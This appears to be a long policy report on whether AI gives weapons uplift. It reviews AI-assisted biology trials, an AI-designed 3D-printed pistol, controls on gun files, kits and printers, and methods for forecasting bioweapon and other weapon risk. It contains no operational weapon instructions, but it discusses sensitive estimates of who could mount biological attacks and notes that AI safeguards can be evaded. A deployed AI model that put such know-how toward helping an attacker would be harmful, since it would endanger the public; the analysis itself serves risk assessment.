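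Models seem to find it harder to decide what to do next than to explain what has happened. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the information available at 20 decision points in real laboratory records and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria. They generally interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. A one-sentence hint often corrected them, so they seem to have had the knowledge without seeing that it applied. A novice, unlike an experienced supervisor, can't give that hint. However, the scoring treats the laboratory's actual decision as correct, and another good scientist might have chosen differently.

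### Other trials with people

Several other trials have compared people with and without AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a July paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists those published since 2023. They include small trials by the AI company Anthropic and a computer-based trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The table gives the main ones.

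| Trial | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning exercise, 2024 | 15 teams playing attackers, with a model and the web or the web alone | No significant gain |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts in three groups | No significant gain |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people in a laboratory | No evidence of a gain |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 people in a laboratory, half with AI | AI group did somewhat better, but too few people to be sure |
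| Trial of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Controlled trial, plus testing by experts | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times as high with AI |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices at computers, with AI or the internet alone | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory, with AI or the internet alone | No significant gain |

Neither of the two clear gains comes from novices doing laboratory work. The larger, the 4.16-fold improvement, comes from a study of two groups. Ten participants without a scientific background spent two months answering written and multiple-choice questions. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, did longer computing tasks, typically one each.

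Models already do very well on several of the tests in that study, including the Virology Capabilities Test, so a novice could get a good score by copying the model's answers. The novices often did worse than the same models alone, which suggests that they sometimes rejected a correct answer. The study is good evidence that AI lets untrained people produce expert-looking work on a screen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, draws a similar distinction, concluding that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

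The laboratory trials other than Hong and colleagues' are too small to be conclusive. With five people in each group, one person's poor performance can change the result. The trials from 2024 also tested models that are very out of date.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns people who already have some training. AI may help them more than it helps novices, as Richard Moulange suggested, because they can ask better questions, notice bad advice and handle the equipment. But none of the larger trials in the table tested trained biologists in a laboratory with and without AI. METR explains that such trials are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success is difficult to define in work that nobody has done before.

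Some evidence comes from actual use. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people had used its Claude models for research that could have supported biological weapons, and all five involved scientists, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). This fits the idea that trained people get further with AI, but five cases are very few, and a company looking for dangerous biology is more likely to notice a technical question from a scientist than a vague one from a beginner. Research that could support a weapon can also have a legitimate purpose.

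### How far models have moved on since 2025

The novices in Active Site's trial used models that AI companies have since replaced several times. METR notes that four new leading models came out during the trial, which took a team of four more than a year to organise. The results of laboratory trials are therefore always likely to be about models that people have stopped using. METR recommends running a trial about every six months and using the results to check what scores on the quicker written tests mean. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum by the standards of AI companies.

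The most direct evidence of progress comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled the novices. The newer models also coped much better with badly written questions, which novices often ask. This removes two of the known reasons for the poor result in 2025. Novices would still need to recognise a healthy sample and handle it properly, and nobody has yet shown how often they would succeed with a 2026 model.

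A pilot study in software gives a rough idea of how quickly AI help can improve. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours trying to make a piece of software run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The baseline was an older model, not the internet, so the study measures only the latest part of the uplift. Software developers can also test a model's suggestions at once, whereas laboratory work is slower and it may be unclear why a sample died.

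The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected slow progress. After seeing the 2025 results, they gave a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would finish the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it repeated it in 2030. These forecasts now look low. The forecasters had just been surprised by how little AI helped, and may have overcorrected. They also answered before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from errors that newer models avoid. Parry and colleagues also mention that models' scores on written tests have tended to rise faster than forecasters expect.

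No repeat with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so nobody can check these forecasts yet.

### The AI-designed pistol of October 2026

The one direct case for guns dates from October 2026, when Cody Wilson, who had released the Liberator 13 years earlier, showed a printed pistol that he called "the first AI-made gun". The technology site The Verge reported on it, and other outlets repeated the main points. Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm* describes a crude single-shot weapon that closely resembles the Liberator. Wilson designed it with an AI model that he had trained on a large online library of existing gun designs.

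A reporter from The Verge watched the test. The pistol misfired on the first attempt, then fired twice, according to *Американец распечатал на 3D-принтере стреляющий пистолет, созданный нейросетью* (2026), from the Russian news site Life.ru.

A firearms historian told The Verge that the AI appeared to have started a trigger guard on the gun and left it unfinished "for no apparent reason". *Notorious 3D-Printed Gun Activist Debuts 'AI That Can Generate Guns'* (Hawking, 2026) also reports that the grip seemed to be upside down. These mistakes suggest that the model imitated how guns look without tracking what each feature is for. A person who had never handled a gun might not have noticed them.

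Wilson says that he made the pistol by talking to the model in ordinary language and that anyone else could do the same (Landymore, 2026, *We Regret to Inform You That "GatGPT" Is Exactly What It Sounds*). He had also claimed too much for the Liberator in 2013. The test doesn't show that anyone else could do it, because Wilson has worked on printed guns since 2012 and knew what to ask for, which suggestions to reject and how to test the result without getting hurt. To find out what the model adds for beginners, somebody would have to compare those who used it with those who did not.

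It is also unclear how much of the design was new. A model trained on thousands of guns can produce a working design by staying close to one of them, and this pistol stayed close to Wilson's own. Two successful shots show that the design can work, but they are too few to show how reliable it is or how long it would last.

Even a much better AI-designed gun might provide little uplift, because beginners can already download free, tested designs. Wilson's pistol is far worse than guns that hobbyists published years ago.

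AI could make more difference to designers, since so few people have done the harder design work. Wilson predicts that new designs will appear much faster as users and AI work back and forth. Justin Wagner of Everytown worries more about beginners, and told The Verge that Wilson "wants to lower the barrier to entry". Wilson's prediction is plausible for the drawing stage, but volunteer testers would still have to make each version, fire it and report what broke, and they would have more work if untested designs arrived faster.

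The pistol is a poor guide to what AI will be able to design in a few years, just as the Liberator was a poor guide to the FGC-9. A clearer sign of progress would be experienced hobbyists choosing an AI's design over their own because it works better.

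## What the controls on files, kits and printers achieved

Beginners have little need for an AI model's help with gun design while free, tested plans are online. Governments have tried to restrict those plans since 2013, and these laws have mainly given police a reason to arrest people earlier. Governments have also regulated the companies that sell gun kits. Police in some places have recovered fewer ghost guns since those rules began, but gun crime has fallen too, so the rules may not be the cause. In 2026 governments began to regulate 3D printers, but those laws have not yet changed any printers.

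### Files

In May 2013 the US State Department used its powers over arms exports to make Cody Wilson take down the Liberator's plans, but other websites had already copied them. Wilson sued the department in 2015 with backing from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, according to Liberty News Now's *3D Printed Gun Designer Files Lawsuit* (2015). The two sides settled in 2018, and a federal judge then stopped Wilson from posting the files for free.

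The dispute lasted five years and concerned one publisher. Others kept publishing, and the most influential designer after Wilson, Jacob Duygu, lived in Germany. The dip in new plans in 2017 and 2018 came four years after the order, so it probably had another cause. Worries about export rules did contribute to one small change, which was to leave a capability out of the Urutau.

Other governments have made it a crime to have the files. UNIDIR lists Australia, Canada, Jamaica, North Macedonia and Singapore, and reports a similar proposal in the UK. In February 2026 the European Commission proposed that every EU country set a maximum sentence of at least two years for illegally creating, acquiring, possessing or sharing such files. Judges could still give shorter sentences. The corresponding figures are five years for possessing illegal guns, components or ammunition, and eight for making or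 trafficking guns.

These laws can work even when the publisher lives abroad, and they let police act before a suspect has made anything. It is harder to tell whether they deter people. A law against files adds a new offence, so recorded cases may rise even if fewer people print guns. Researchers could learn more by asking people who considered printing a gun why they stopped, but researchers know of very few. The Singaporean teenager who decided against it cited cost and technical problems, not the country's law on files.

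American states have concentrated on people who share the files. New York's 2026 budget law makes it a felony to distribute or sell gun-printing code without gunsmith and federal firearms licences, according to Farrar's law review article *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. In California, people who give the code to unlicensed individuals can be sued, and a California Department of Justice bulletin (2025) also lists a new crime of facilitating illegal gunmaking.

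Free-speech advocates fear that New York's law could apply to journalists and researchers who study printed guns. Farrar points out that the Supreme Court has not decided whether the code for printing guns is more like protected speech or more like a gun component. If it is speech, the Constitution protects it much more strongly, and courts may strike down the state laws.

### Kits

Kit sellers are easier to regulate than files because they are businesses with bank accounts and customers. The federal rule of 2022 requires companies that make gun kits and partly finished frames to get a licence, put serial numbers on their products and run background checks on buyers, as makers of other commercial guns already had to, according to Reuters' *Biden-era 'ghost guns' restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026).

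The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in March 2025, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. It held that the Gun Control Act of 1968 gave ATF the authority to adopt the rule, because the word "weapon" can describe "unfinished objects when their intended function is clear". The Court did not decide whether the rule was constitutional.

On 17 August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, found that the rule violated the right to bear arms and was too vague. His order is permanent, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), but it protects only Wilson's company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, and it covers only some of the company's products. The executive director of Everytown's legal arm called the decision "egregiously wrong" and said he expected the Justice Department to appeal.

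Ghost gun recoveries have fallen in several places since the rule took effect in August 2022. The national count, excluding conversion devices, dipped in 2023. New York City's seizures up to early August of each year fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025, then partly rebounded in 2026. In California, police recoveries of ghost guns as crime guns fell 17% in 2025 and were down 37% from 2021, according to the governor's office in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026).

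The rule is a plausible cause, but the timing is not a perfect fit. New York's seizures peaked in 2024, two years after the rule took effect. California's percentages imply a fall of about 24% over the three years to 2024 and 17% in 2025 alone. Some delay is likely, since kits sold before the rule can turn up in crimes years later. But firearm homicides in California also fell 19% in 2025, so police may have recovered fewer ghost guns because there was less gun crime. A fall in ghost guns as a share of all recovered guns would be better evidence that the rule worked.

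In New York, the federal rule overlapped with the lawsuits and enforcement that police credit for the decline, and with the shipment laws, which Kriegstein dates to 2022 and 2025. Nobody seems to have separated the effects of these measures from that of the rule.

### Whether makers moved to printing

In 2021, the Justice Department's auditors predicted that some people would turn to printers if kits became harder to buy. Printed guns did become more common in American cities, but printers and designs were improving anyway, and recorded cases around the world had already jumped in 2021, before the rule.

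Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) describes printed guns and parts as "increasingly recovered" across California. If that is right, printing's share of the state's ghost guns is growing while the total shrinks, much as in New York. This pattern is consistent with some kit builders switching to printing while most did not, but also with nobody switching and printing growing for other reasons.

To tell the two apart, researchers would need monthly counts from the same city, before and after August 2022, that separate printed frames from factory-made unfinished ones. ATF's tracing system doesn't have these counts, because police had no proper way to report a printed gun in it until August 2024. Some city police departments may have suitable records.

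Researchers could also compare states that had already restricted kits with states that had not. If the federal rule pushed people towards printing, printed guns should have increased more in the states without earlier restrictions. The type of gun is another clue, since former kit builders would probably make parts-kit firearms and have little reason to attempt a hybrid. The Texas ruling may eventually provide a test in the opposite direction, but it covers so few products that any effect would be hard to detect.

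### Printers

Everytown's 2025 report *Printing Violence* recommended software that would recognise gun files and refuse to print them. *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws* (Stevenson, 2026) identifies the report as one origin of the state bills that followed. Prosecutors have also approached manufacturers directly. Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, wrote to a Chinese printer company in 2025, and in 2026 the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence asked three large manufacturers to block the printing of guns, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026).

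New York became the first state to legislate, in a budget law signed on 27 May 2026 (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026), and California followed on 26 September. Both laws would require software that checks every design before the machine prints it and blocks guns and conversion devices. Bragg said in ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) that this could be a "complete game changer". However, both laws delay the requirement until experts have shown that blocking is feasible (New York State Senate, *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers*, 2026; GovBuddy, *AB 2047*, 2026).

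| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | An expert working group, then a state agency | ASTM International, a private standards body, then the state's Department of Justice |
| Timetable | About two years for study and rules, with the requirement starting in 2029 at the earliest | Up to two years for rules once ASTM has a standard, then one more year |
| If blocking is not feasible | No rules until the working group changes its mind | No requirement, and the department can stop checking for a standard in July 2029 |
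| Machines | Printers, and machines that cut objects from a digital file | Printers, except those used only for making film and theatre props |
| Gun files for developers | The state may build a library, with restricted access | People who share files only to develop blocking are safe from civil lawsuits |

California's legislators weakened their bill before passing it. An earlier version would have banned the sale of printers without blocking software from 1 December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the software in order to make guns, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). The final version has neither provision. If ASTM published a standard just before the 2029 deadline, the requirement might not begin until 2032.

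Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that ASTM will never publish a standard because reliable detection is impossible, which leaves the law "effectively neutered". Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, told the Associated Press (republished by ABC News) that the technology is "ready to be applied to this problem". Neither is neutral, since Stevenson writes for the 3D-printing trade and Chultarsky's employer could profit from the laws. They may also have different tasks in mind. Software can surely recognise an exact copy of a known file, but recognising an unfamiliar design without also blocking harmless objects is much harder.

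UNIDIR lists four limits of blocking software. It needs constant updates to keep up with new designs, people can evade it, it may block harmless objects, and it depends on federal legislation to make companies comply. AI might eventually help keep the software up to date and make it harder to evade, but UNIDIR says it is not yet clear whether it will.

Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that the association backs the laws but that "it's not going to work". David Tobin, who has campaigned against such bills, objects that California's bill "regulates a tool, not the crime" (the wording is from the headline of Listek (2026), *Why California's 3D Printer Bill Worries the Industry*). The National Rifle Association says the measures restrict only people who already obey the law.

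Privacy advocates object to the checking itself. *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls New York's requirement "surveillance and censorship" because software would have to examine everything people print. If the software sent designs to a company's computers for checking, it could expose artists' and businesses' unpublished work. EFF also warns that established manufacturers could use their influence on New York's working group to shut out competitors. Once the software exists, someone could extend it to other objects. Farrar mentions fears that it might one day block protest symbols or spare parts that infringe a patent or copyright, though New York has no plans for this.

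Determined criminals will probably get round the software, but that alone doesn't show that the laws will fail. Supporters hope the inconvenience will discourage most people, and a beginner who depends on a ready-made file is easier to discourage than an experienced designer. The laws might work best on young people who print conversion devices. But UNIDIR attributes most production of printed guns to organised crime groups and traffickers, who have more reason to persist.

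Any effect will also be slow, because California's law exempts existing machines (Morales, 2026, *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*). Decker estimates that there are over 3 million 3D printers in the world, but the true number must be well above that, since China exported 2.46 million in the first four months of 2026 alone. Every printer bought before the requirement begins will stay in use without blocking until it wears out. However, New York and California are such large markets that manufacturers might put blocking software in every printer they sell.

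### Tracing

Tracing can make people who build guns more likely to get caught afterwards, though it does not stop them from building one. Serial numbers make guns built from kits traceable. Six American states also require serial numbers on printed guns, and another 11 generally prohibit printed guns, according to an Everytown count reported by the Associated Press. But the maker of a printed gun has to add the number, and someone planning a crime is unlikely to do so.

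Forensic researchers are therefore looking for evidence that the maker leaves by accident, such as the chemical signature of the plastic or marks from a particular printer. UNIDIR calls these methods limited but useful to investigators and prosecutors, and expects finer scanning to improve them. The methods probably help most when police already have a suspect's printer to compare, because a mark on the plastic doesn't lead them to an unknown maker the way a serial number can lead them to an unknown buyer.

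The Secure Information Embedding and Extraction framework, a research project, is meant to provide something closer to a serial number. It hides in each printed object a unique fingerprint designed to survive breakage and tampering. UNIDIR considers this promising, but printer companies would have to adopt it, and printers already in people's homes would presumably lack it.

According to UNIDIR, police also do not seem to share intelligence on printed guns beyond regional exchanges. It suggests adding this intelligence to iARMS, INTERPOL's firearms database. From 2022 to 2025, the CEASEFIRE project, which involved the EU, Europol and INTERPOL, worked on AI tools to detect gun trafficking and the online spread of gun files. UNIDIR recommends expanding pilot projects that succeed, but gives no results for CEASEFIRE.

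### Comparable controls on AI

Publishers can't take back a gun file or an open-weight model once people have copied it, so an order like the State Department's comes too late. But while anyone with talent and a computer can design a gun, and hobbyists in many countries do, few organisations have the money and equipment to train a leading AI model. A government could therefore deal with those organisations before they release a model, which was never realistic with gun designers.

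Controlling people who already have an open-weight model would be harder than controlling people who have a gun file. A gun file has few uses apart from making a gun, so a country can ban it with little effect on everyone else, whereas a ban on possessing an open-weight model would affect a huge number of ordinary uses. The laws in Australia, Canada and Singapore are therefore a poor precedent for open-weight models, although a government could still punish people who use one to plan a weapon.

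A kit seller resembles a supplier of controlled materials, such as laboratory goods with both medical and weapons uses. Both can check who is buying, keep records and refuse a sale. An AI model can give advice but can't deliver materials, so screening by suppliers works the same whichever model a customer has used. The fall in ghost guns is mildly encouraging because, if the kit rules caused even part of it, controls on goods can still have some effect after the information has spread.

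The similarity is weaker when it comes to alternatives. People who could no longer buy a kit could print a frame or get an ordinary gun. Of the guns that California police recovered and traced in 2025, 42% originally came from dealers in other states. Screening could do more against a weapon that depends on a material with no good substitute. But most laboratory goods lack the obvious purpose that let the Supreme Court treat a gun kit as a weapon, so their suppliers have to judge the customer as well as the product.

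Suppliers of the most dangerous materials also have less room for error. A rule that kept half of all kits from criminals would be a success. But a screening system that stopped half of the dangerous orders would not reassure most people if a single order could help start an epidemic.

A printer check resembles a safeguard on an AI model that a company runs on its own computers. Both block requests that look dangerous, and both will sometimes block harmless ones. People who build either kind of check need dangerous examples to test it on, which creates another risk. New York's law addresses this risk by restricting access to its library of gun files and forbidding users to pass them on.

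Printers and hosted models differ in who controls the machine. A printer belongs to its user, and an update may never reach it. The company behind a hosted model can improve a safeguard for all its users at once, close the account of someone who keeps asking for help with a weapon, and retire an old model. So if printer blocking fails, that will be weak evidence that hosted safeguards fail too. New York's definition would allow checking through an online service. That would make a printer more like a hosted model, but it would reduce the privacy that EFF wants to protect.

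Checking a printer's output is simpler in one respect than safeguarding an AI model, because it only requires recognising the shapes of certain objects. Whether an AI model's answer is dangerous depends on what someone will do with it, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question about a virus. People can evade both printer checks and AI safeguards. Safeguards on hosted models also have no effect on open-weight models, much as a new printer law has no effect on old printers, so they are most useful while open-weight models remain clearly worse at the dangerous task.

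## Using the gun case to forecast other weapons

Printed guns are a single case, so a forecaster using them to predict what will happen with other weapons has to decide which other cases to group with them. Forecasters call this group a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to base a forecast on. For example, someone planning to replace a kitchen can ask ten neighbours how long the job took instead of trusting the builder's schedule. This works because kitchens are much alike and many people have replaced one. Weapons differ far more, and there are hardly any past cases for the worst of them.

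The choice of past cases to compare with biological weapons can settle the forecast before anyone looks at the details. If biological weapons belong with printed guns, hobby drones and dynamite, violent amateurs will probably get them eventually, as they did all of those. Past biological weapons programmes suggest instead that even a well-funded state may struggle. The first group is also biased, because people include technologies like printed guns after seeing them spread, and few people keep track of technologies that caused alarm but never spread.

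Righetti breaks a bioterrorist attack into stages and looks for evidence on each, rather than choosing a single reference class for the whole attack. Where biology offers no precedent, he draws comparisons from other fields. A forecaster can use the gun record the same way. It is a reasonable guide to how quickly volunteers improve a design when they can test it, but a poor guide to how many people would try to start an epidemic.

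### Guns, drones and weapons of mass destruction

Six features seem to have helped printed guns spread. The table compares them across five kinds of weapon and adds a row for the harm one successful use can do. The entries are rough judgements, and a specialist could reasonably rate several of them one step higher or lower.

| Feature | Printed guns | Drones | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons |
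|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, safe testing | Fairly, where shooting is legal | Yes | No | No, and results come slowly | No |
| Lawful hobbyists | Many, mostly in the US | Very many | None | None, but many trained biologists | None |
| Tolerance of error | Moderate | High | Low to moderate | Low | Very low |
| Ordinary materials | Yes, for hybrids | Yes | In part | In part | No |
| Visible success | Frequent | Frequent | Rare | Very rare | Only by states |
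| Willing makers | Many | Many | Very few | Very few | Very few |
| Harm per successful use | Usually a few deaths at most | Usually a few deaths, more in war | A few deaths to thousands | A few deaths to millions | Tens of thousands of deaths or more |

Drones are the closest match, and armed groups took them up earlier than printed guns. In 2017 the Islamic State flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours, using a mix of cheap commercial and homemade aircraft, and almost stopped the Iraqi army from moving, according to Hammes (2020) in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*. Small Wars Journal's *Terrorist Innovation Model and Drone Adoption Explained* (2026) reports Rueben Dass's argument that terrorists rarely invent anything and mostly adapt or copy existing tools. If so, armed groups took up drones earlier because they could buy working ones, while somebody still had to design a good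 printed gun.

Guns probably differ most from the weapons that worry people about AI in how easily they can be tested. A gun designer learns within a second whether a shot worked, and a drone pilot who makes a mistake usually loses only the drone. Biological work produces slower and less clear results. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* reports that the American and Soviet programmes sometimes had contamination problems they could not solve, and that some of their agents failed partway through development. Those programmes had professional staff and did not have to hide from the police, whereas a lone amateur would get fewer attempts and learn less from each one.

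Biology has a pool of skilled people somewhat like the gun hobby's. The United States has roughly 100,000 life science academics and doctoral students, according to figures that Olvera cites, and their lawful work teaches them some of the relevant techniques. But unlike gun hobbyists, they don't build weapons and post the results. Much the same is true of chemistry.

Tolerance of error is hard to rate because a weapon that works badly can still kill people. Crude guns have been good enough for assassins because a gun that jams after three shots can still kill someone. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway fell short of the cult's aims but killed 14 people. David Manheim told Transformer that its members hadn't worked out where or how to release their chemical weapon. With a contagious disease, a mistake could end the project or start an unintended outbreak. A low rating therefore means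 that the maker is unlikely to get the intended result, but failure could still do harm.

Nuclear weapons share almost nothing with printed guns, since amateurs can't make or buy the nuclear material. Experts also tend to expect AI to help less with nuclear weapons. For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) drew on a year of surveys, interviews and workshops with specialists, many of whom advise governments. They expect AI to make work on nuclear weapons more efficient without enabling new actors to build them, to bring only incremental gains for chemical weapons, and to leave many existing obstacles to biological weapons in place. Their forecasts cover the five to ten years from 2025. AI has advanced a great deal since the study, so the forecasts deserve less weight than the reasons behind them, especially that more work remains after someone obtains the dangerous material.

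### Why harm per use changes the forecast

Forecasting harm requires estimating how much damage each attack would do, as well as how many attacks will happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals use one weapon 100 times a year and kill one person each time, while a second weapon has a one in 500 chance each year of killing 100,000 people. The second weapon kills more people on average, 200 a year compared with 100, although most people would live their whole lives without seeing it used.

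Recorded shootings with printed guns are rare, but the same rate of use would be a disaster for a weapon that could kill thousands. Righetti assumes that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. He also assumes that only about one release in five would cause an epidemic. Assuming that every release kills 10 million people would therefore overstate the danger about twentyfold, because it counts five times as many epidemics and four times as many deaths in each as his central estimate.

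Averages also leave out why the two weapons seem so different to a government. Police chiefs can watch gun deaths rise and respond. The second weapon would kill no one for centuries and then cause a catastrophe, so they could act only on a forecast.

### Cronin's account of what spreads

The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin has a more general theory of which technologies spread to violent groups. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) distinguishes closed innovation, in which governments and experts restrict access to expensive systems, from open innovation, in which anyone can buy a technology and tinker with it. In her theory, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "proliferate" slowly and are monitored as they spread, whereas hobbyists' technologies "diffuse" as radios and cars did.

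In *Power to the People*, Cronin lists the qualities that make a technology attractive to violent groups. Such a technology is accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, effective, and useful for many things. It is usually no longer cutting-edge and is sold off the shelf. It can be combined with other new technologies and used in unexpected ways. It also has what Cronin calls symbolic resonance, a meaning that makes it more potent than its practical effect alone.

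The book's main cases are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. Alfred Nobel developed dynamite for civil engineering, armies found it unsuitable for artillery, and anarchists made it the signature weapon of the late nineteenth century. Hammes reports Cronin's finding that most of 1,291 recorded bombings happened within 150 miles of an explosives factory. This fits the idea that access matters, although the factories may simply have been near cities, where there were more targets. The Kalashnikov began as a closed technology that Stalin kept even from his North Korean allies. It spread after his successors let other countries make it.

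Printed guns partly fit the theory. The Liberator already had most of the listed qualities in 2013. It was cheap, small and easy to hide, and it depended on a consumer product and a free file. But it was hardly effective, and violent groups mostly left printed guns alone until better designs appeared. The list doesn't show which qualities matter most, and effectiveness may be closer to a requirement than to one item among a dozen.

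Symbolic resonance is the theory's best contribution here, because a forecaster who weighed only practical advantages and drawbacks would miss it. Veilleux-Lepage applied it to printed guns in 2021, noting that making a weapon without the government's knowledge appeals to people who hate government control. Users of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront had praised the Liberator as the work of white inventors, though some worried that their enemies would print guns too. The man who attacked the synagogue in Halle wrote that he wanted to "prove the viability of improvised weapons". *Printing Terror* found symbolism and ideology among the four main motives of right-wing extremists who sought printed guns.

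The theory is less accurate about how widely printed guns spread. A factory-made gun is easier to use and works better than a printed one, and in many countries a criminal can get one more easily. Cronin's list describes a technology by itself, but buyers compare it with the alternatives. Using the list to compare printed guns with ordinary ones gives roughly the right prediction, that printed guns spread most where ordinary ones are scarce. Cronin accepts in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* that most terrorist attacks still rely on familiar tools.

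In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), the political scientist Deborah Avant objected that almost all the qualities on the list also describe useful inventions. A smartphone, for example, has nearly every one of them. The list may help people recognise a weapon that has already spread but be much less useful for picking the next one out of thousands of cheap, handy products. Avant also asked why the book concentrates on those two weapons. Cronin replied that they had an outsized effect on political violence, and that the book also examines explosives and firearms that failed to catch on. That helps, but a proper test would start with technologies scored before anyone knew which of them violent groups would adopt.

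Most cases since then fit Cronin's theory. Broekaret and Clarke, for example, use it to explain why the man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had scouted the area with smart glasses. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with results "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

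However, the theory supports opposite forecasts for biological weapons. Chatbots have most of the qualities on Cronin's list, and the 2020 article counts gene-editing tools and simple forms of AI as open technologies. But it counts biological weapons as closed. It does not address what happens when open tools help someone make a closed weapon, which is what people who warn about AI fear.

### Extrapolating a rising line

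Forecasters who distrust analogies sometimes extend a trend instead. The best-known American series, the count of privately made firearms that police recovered and traced, shows how badly this can go. The count rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to about 27,500 in 2023, roughly a 17-fold increase. It grew by an average of 61% a year, doubling roughly every 18 months.

Another six years at that rate would give about 470,000 homemade guns in 2029, more than the average of about 423,000 crime guns of every kind that American police traced each year between 2017 and 2023. This is possible, but two data points are too few to support the forecast.

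A similar forecast made in 2022 would already have failed. *Printing Terror* cites a rise from 7,517 guns in 2019 to 19,344 in 2021, or 60% a year. At that rate, the total for 2023 would have been nearly 50,000, but the true figure was a little over half that. Growth ran at about 86% a year until 2021 and 19% a year over the next two years, a slowdown hidden by the six-year average. Ghost gun recoveries in New York City and California have also fallen.

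Many things that spread follow an S-shaped curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. The early part of the curve looks much the same whether the plateau is near or far, so even a close fit to the first few years is little help in predicting where growth will stop. In this case, federal regulation of kits may have slowed growth. Some of the early growth may also have come from police learning to recognise ghost guns, which was a one-time change.

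A flat total can also mislead, because part of it may still be growing. In the 20 cities that shared their records with Everytown, recoveries of printed guns rose tenfold between 2020 and 2024, or nearly 80% a year. That growth will also slow at some point. A forecaster does better to ask what is driving the growth and how much of it remains, and to give a range that includes both a plateau and a few more doublings.

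### A funnel with invented numbers

Another approach is to estimate what share of people complete each step between wanting a weapon and using it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people are interested in making some weapon, 20% of them have access to what they need, 10% of those finish it, and 5% of those who finish use it. That leaves 200 people with access, 20 with a finished weapon and one who uses it.

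The next table changes the numbers one at a time. The last column gives the chance of at least one use, assuming that people act independently of one another.

| Scenario | Interested | Have access | Finish | Use it | Expected uses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1 | 63% |
| Completion doubles | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 2 | 86% |
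| Interest doubles as well | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 4 | 98% |
| Access then halves | 2,000 | 10% | 20% | 5% | 2 | 86% |

Because the steps are multiplied together, two moderate changes can together have a large effect. A control on materials can also cancel out an improvement in know-how, even if the know-how remains available. The last column shows a 37% chance of no attack at the starting point, so a period without one would be weak evidence that the danger is small.

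Righetti's interviewees thought about biological attacks in a similar way. Many of them said that no single technical step blocks every attempt, and compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. His estimates cover cases in which AI weakens several of these defences at once. He estimates 14,000 expected deaths a year if AI helps with laboratory work and planning, and 50,000 if it also helps people identify more dangerous viruses. The range around the higher figure runs from 3,000 to nearly a million.

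The simple multiplication works only if changing one step leaves the others unchanged, and often it won't. Suppose that the 200 people with access include 20 who are committed to violence and 180 who are only curious. Ten from each group finish, and one of the ten committed finishers uses the weapon in an attack. If an AI model doubles the number who finish, from 20 to 40, the effect on attacks depends on who the additional finishers are. If they are all curious people who would otherwise have given up, there is still only one attack. If the number of finishers doubles in both groups, and one in ten committed finishers still uses the weapon, there are two.

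Dependence between steps can also make an estimate of the number of capable people too low. Michael Montague, one of the specialists whose figures Olvera reports, began with 400,000 to 700,000 Americans with relevant backgrounds. He assumed that one in ten had the specialised knowledge, that one in ten of those had a suitable laboratory, and that one in 100 of those could work there unsupervised for long enough, which leaves 40 to 70 people. But people with the specialised knowledge probably work in suitable laboratories much more often than other biologists do. If nearly all of them did, and Montague had not already allowed for this, the laboratory step would remove hardly anyone and the answer would be closer to 400 to 700.

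Interest can also depend on ease, since a weapon may attract more people if they believe it is easy to make. Makers who share a source don't act independently. When hobbyists publish a much better guide, everyone's chance of finishing goes up in the same month. An average of one use a year could then mean several years with few or no uses followed by a cluster, which the last column of the table does not allow for.

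### What experts expect from AI and epidemics

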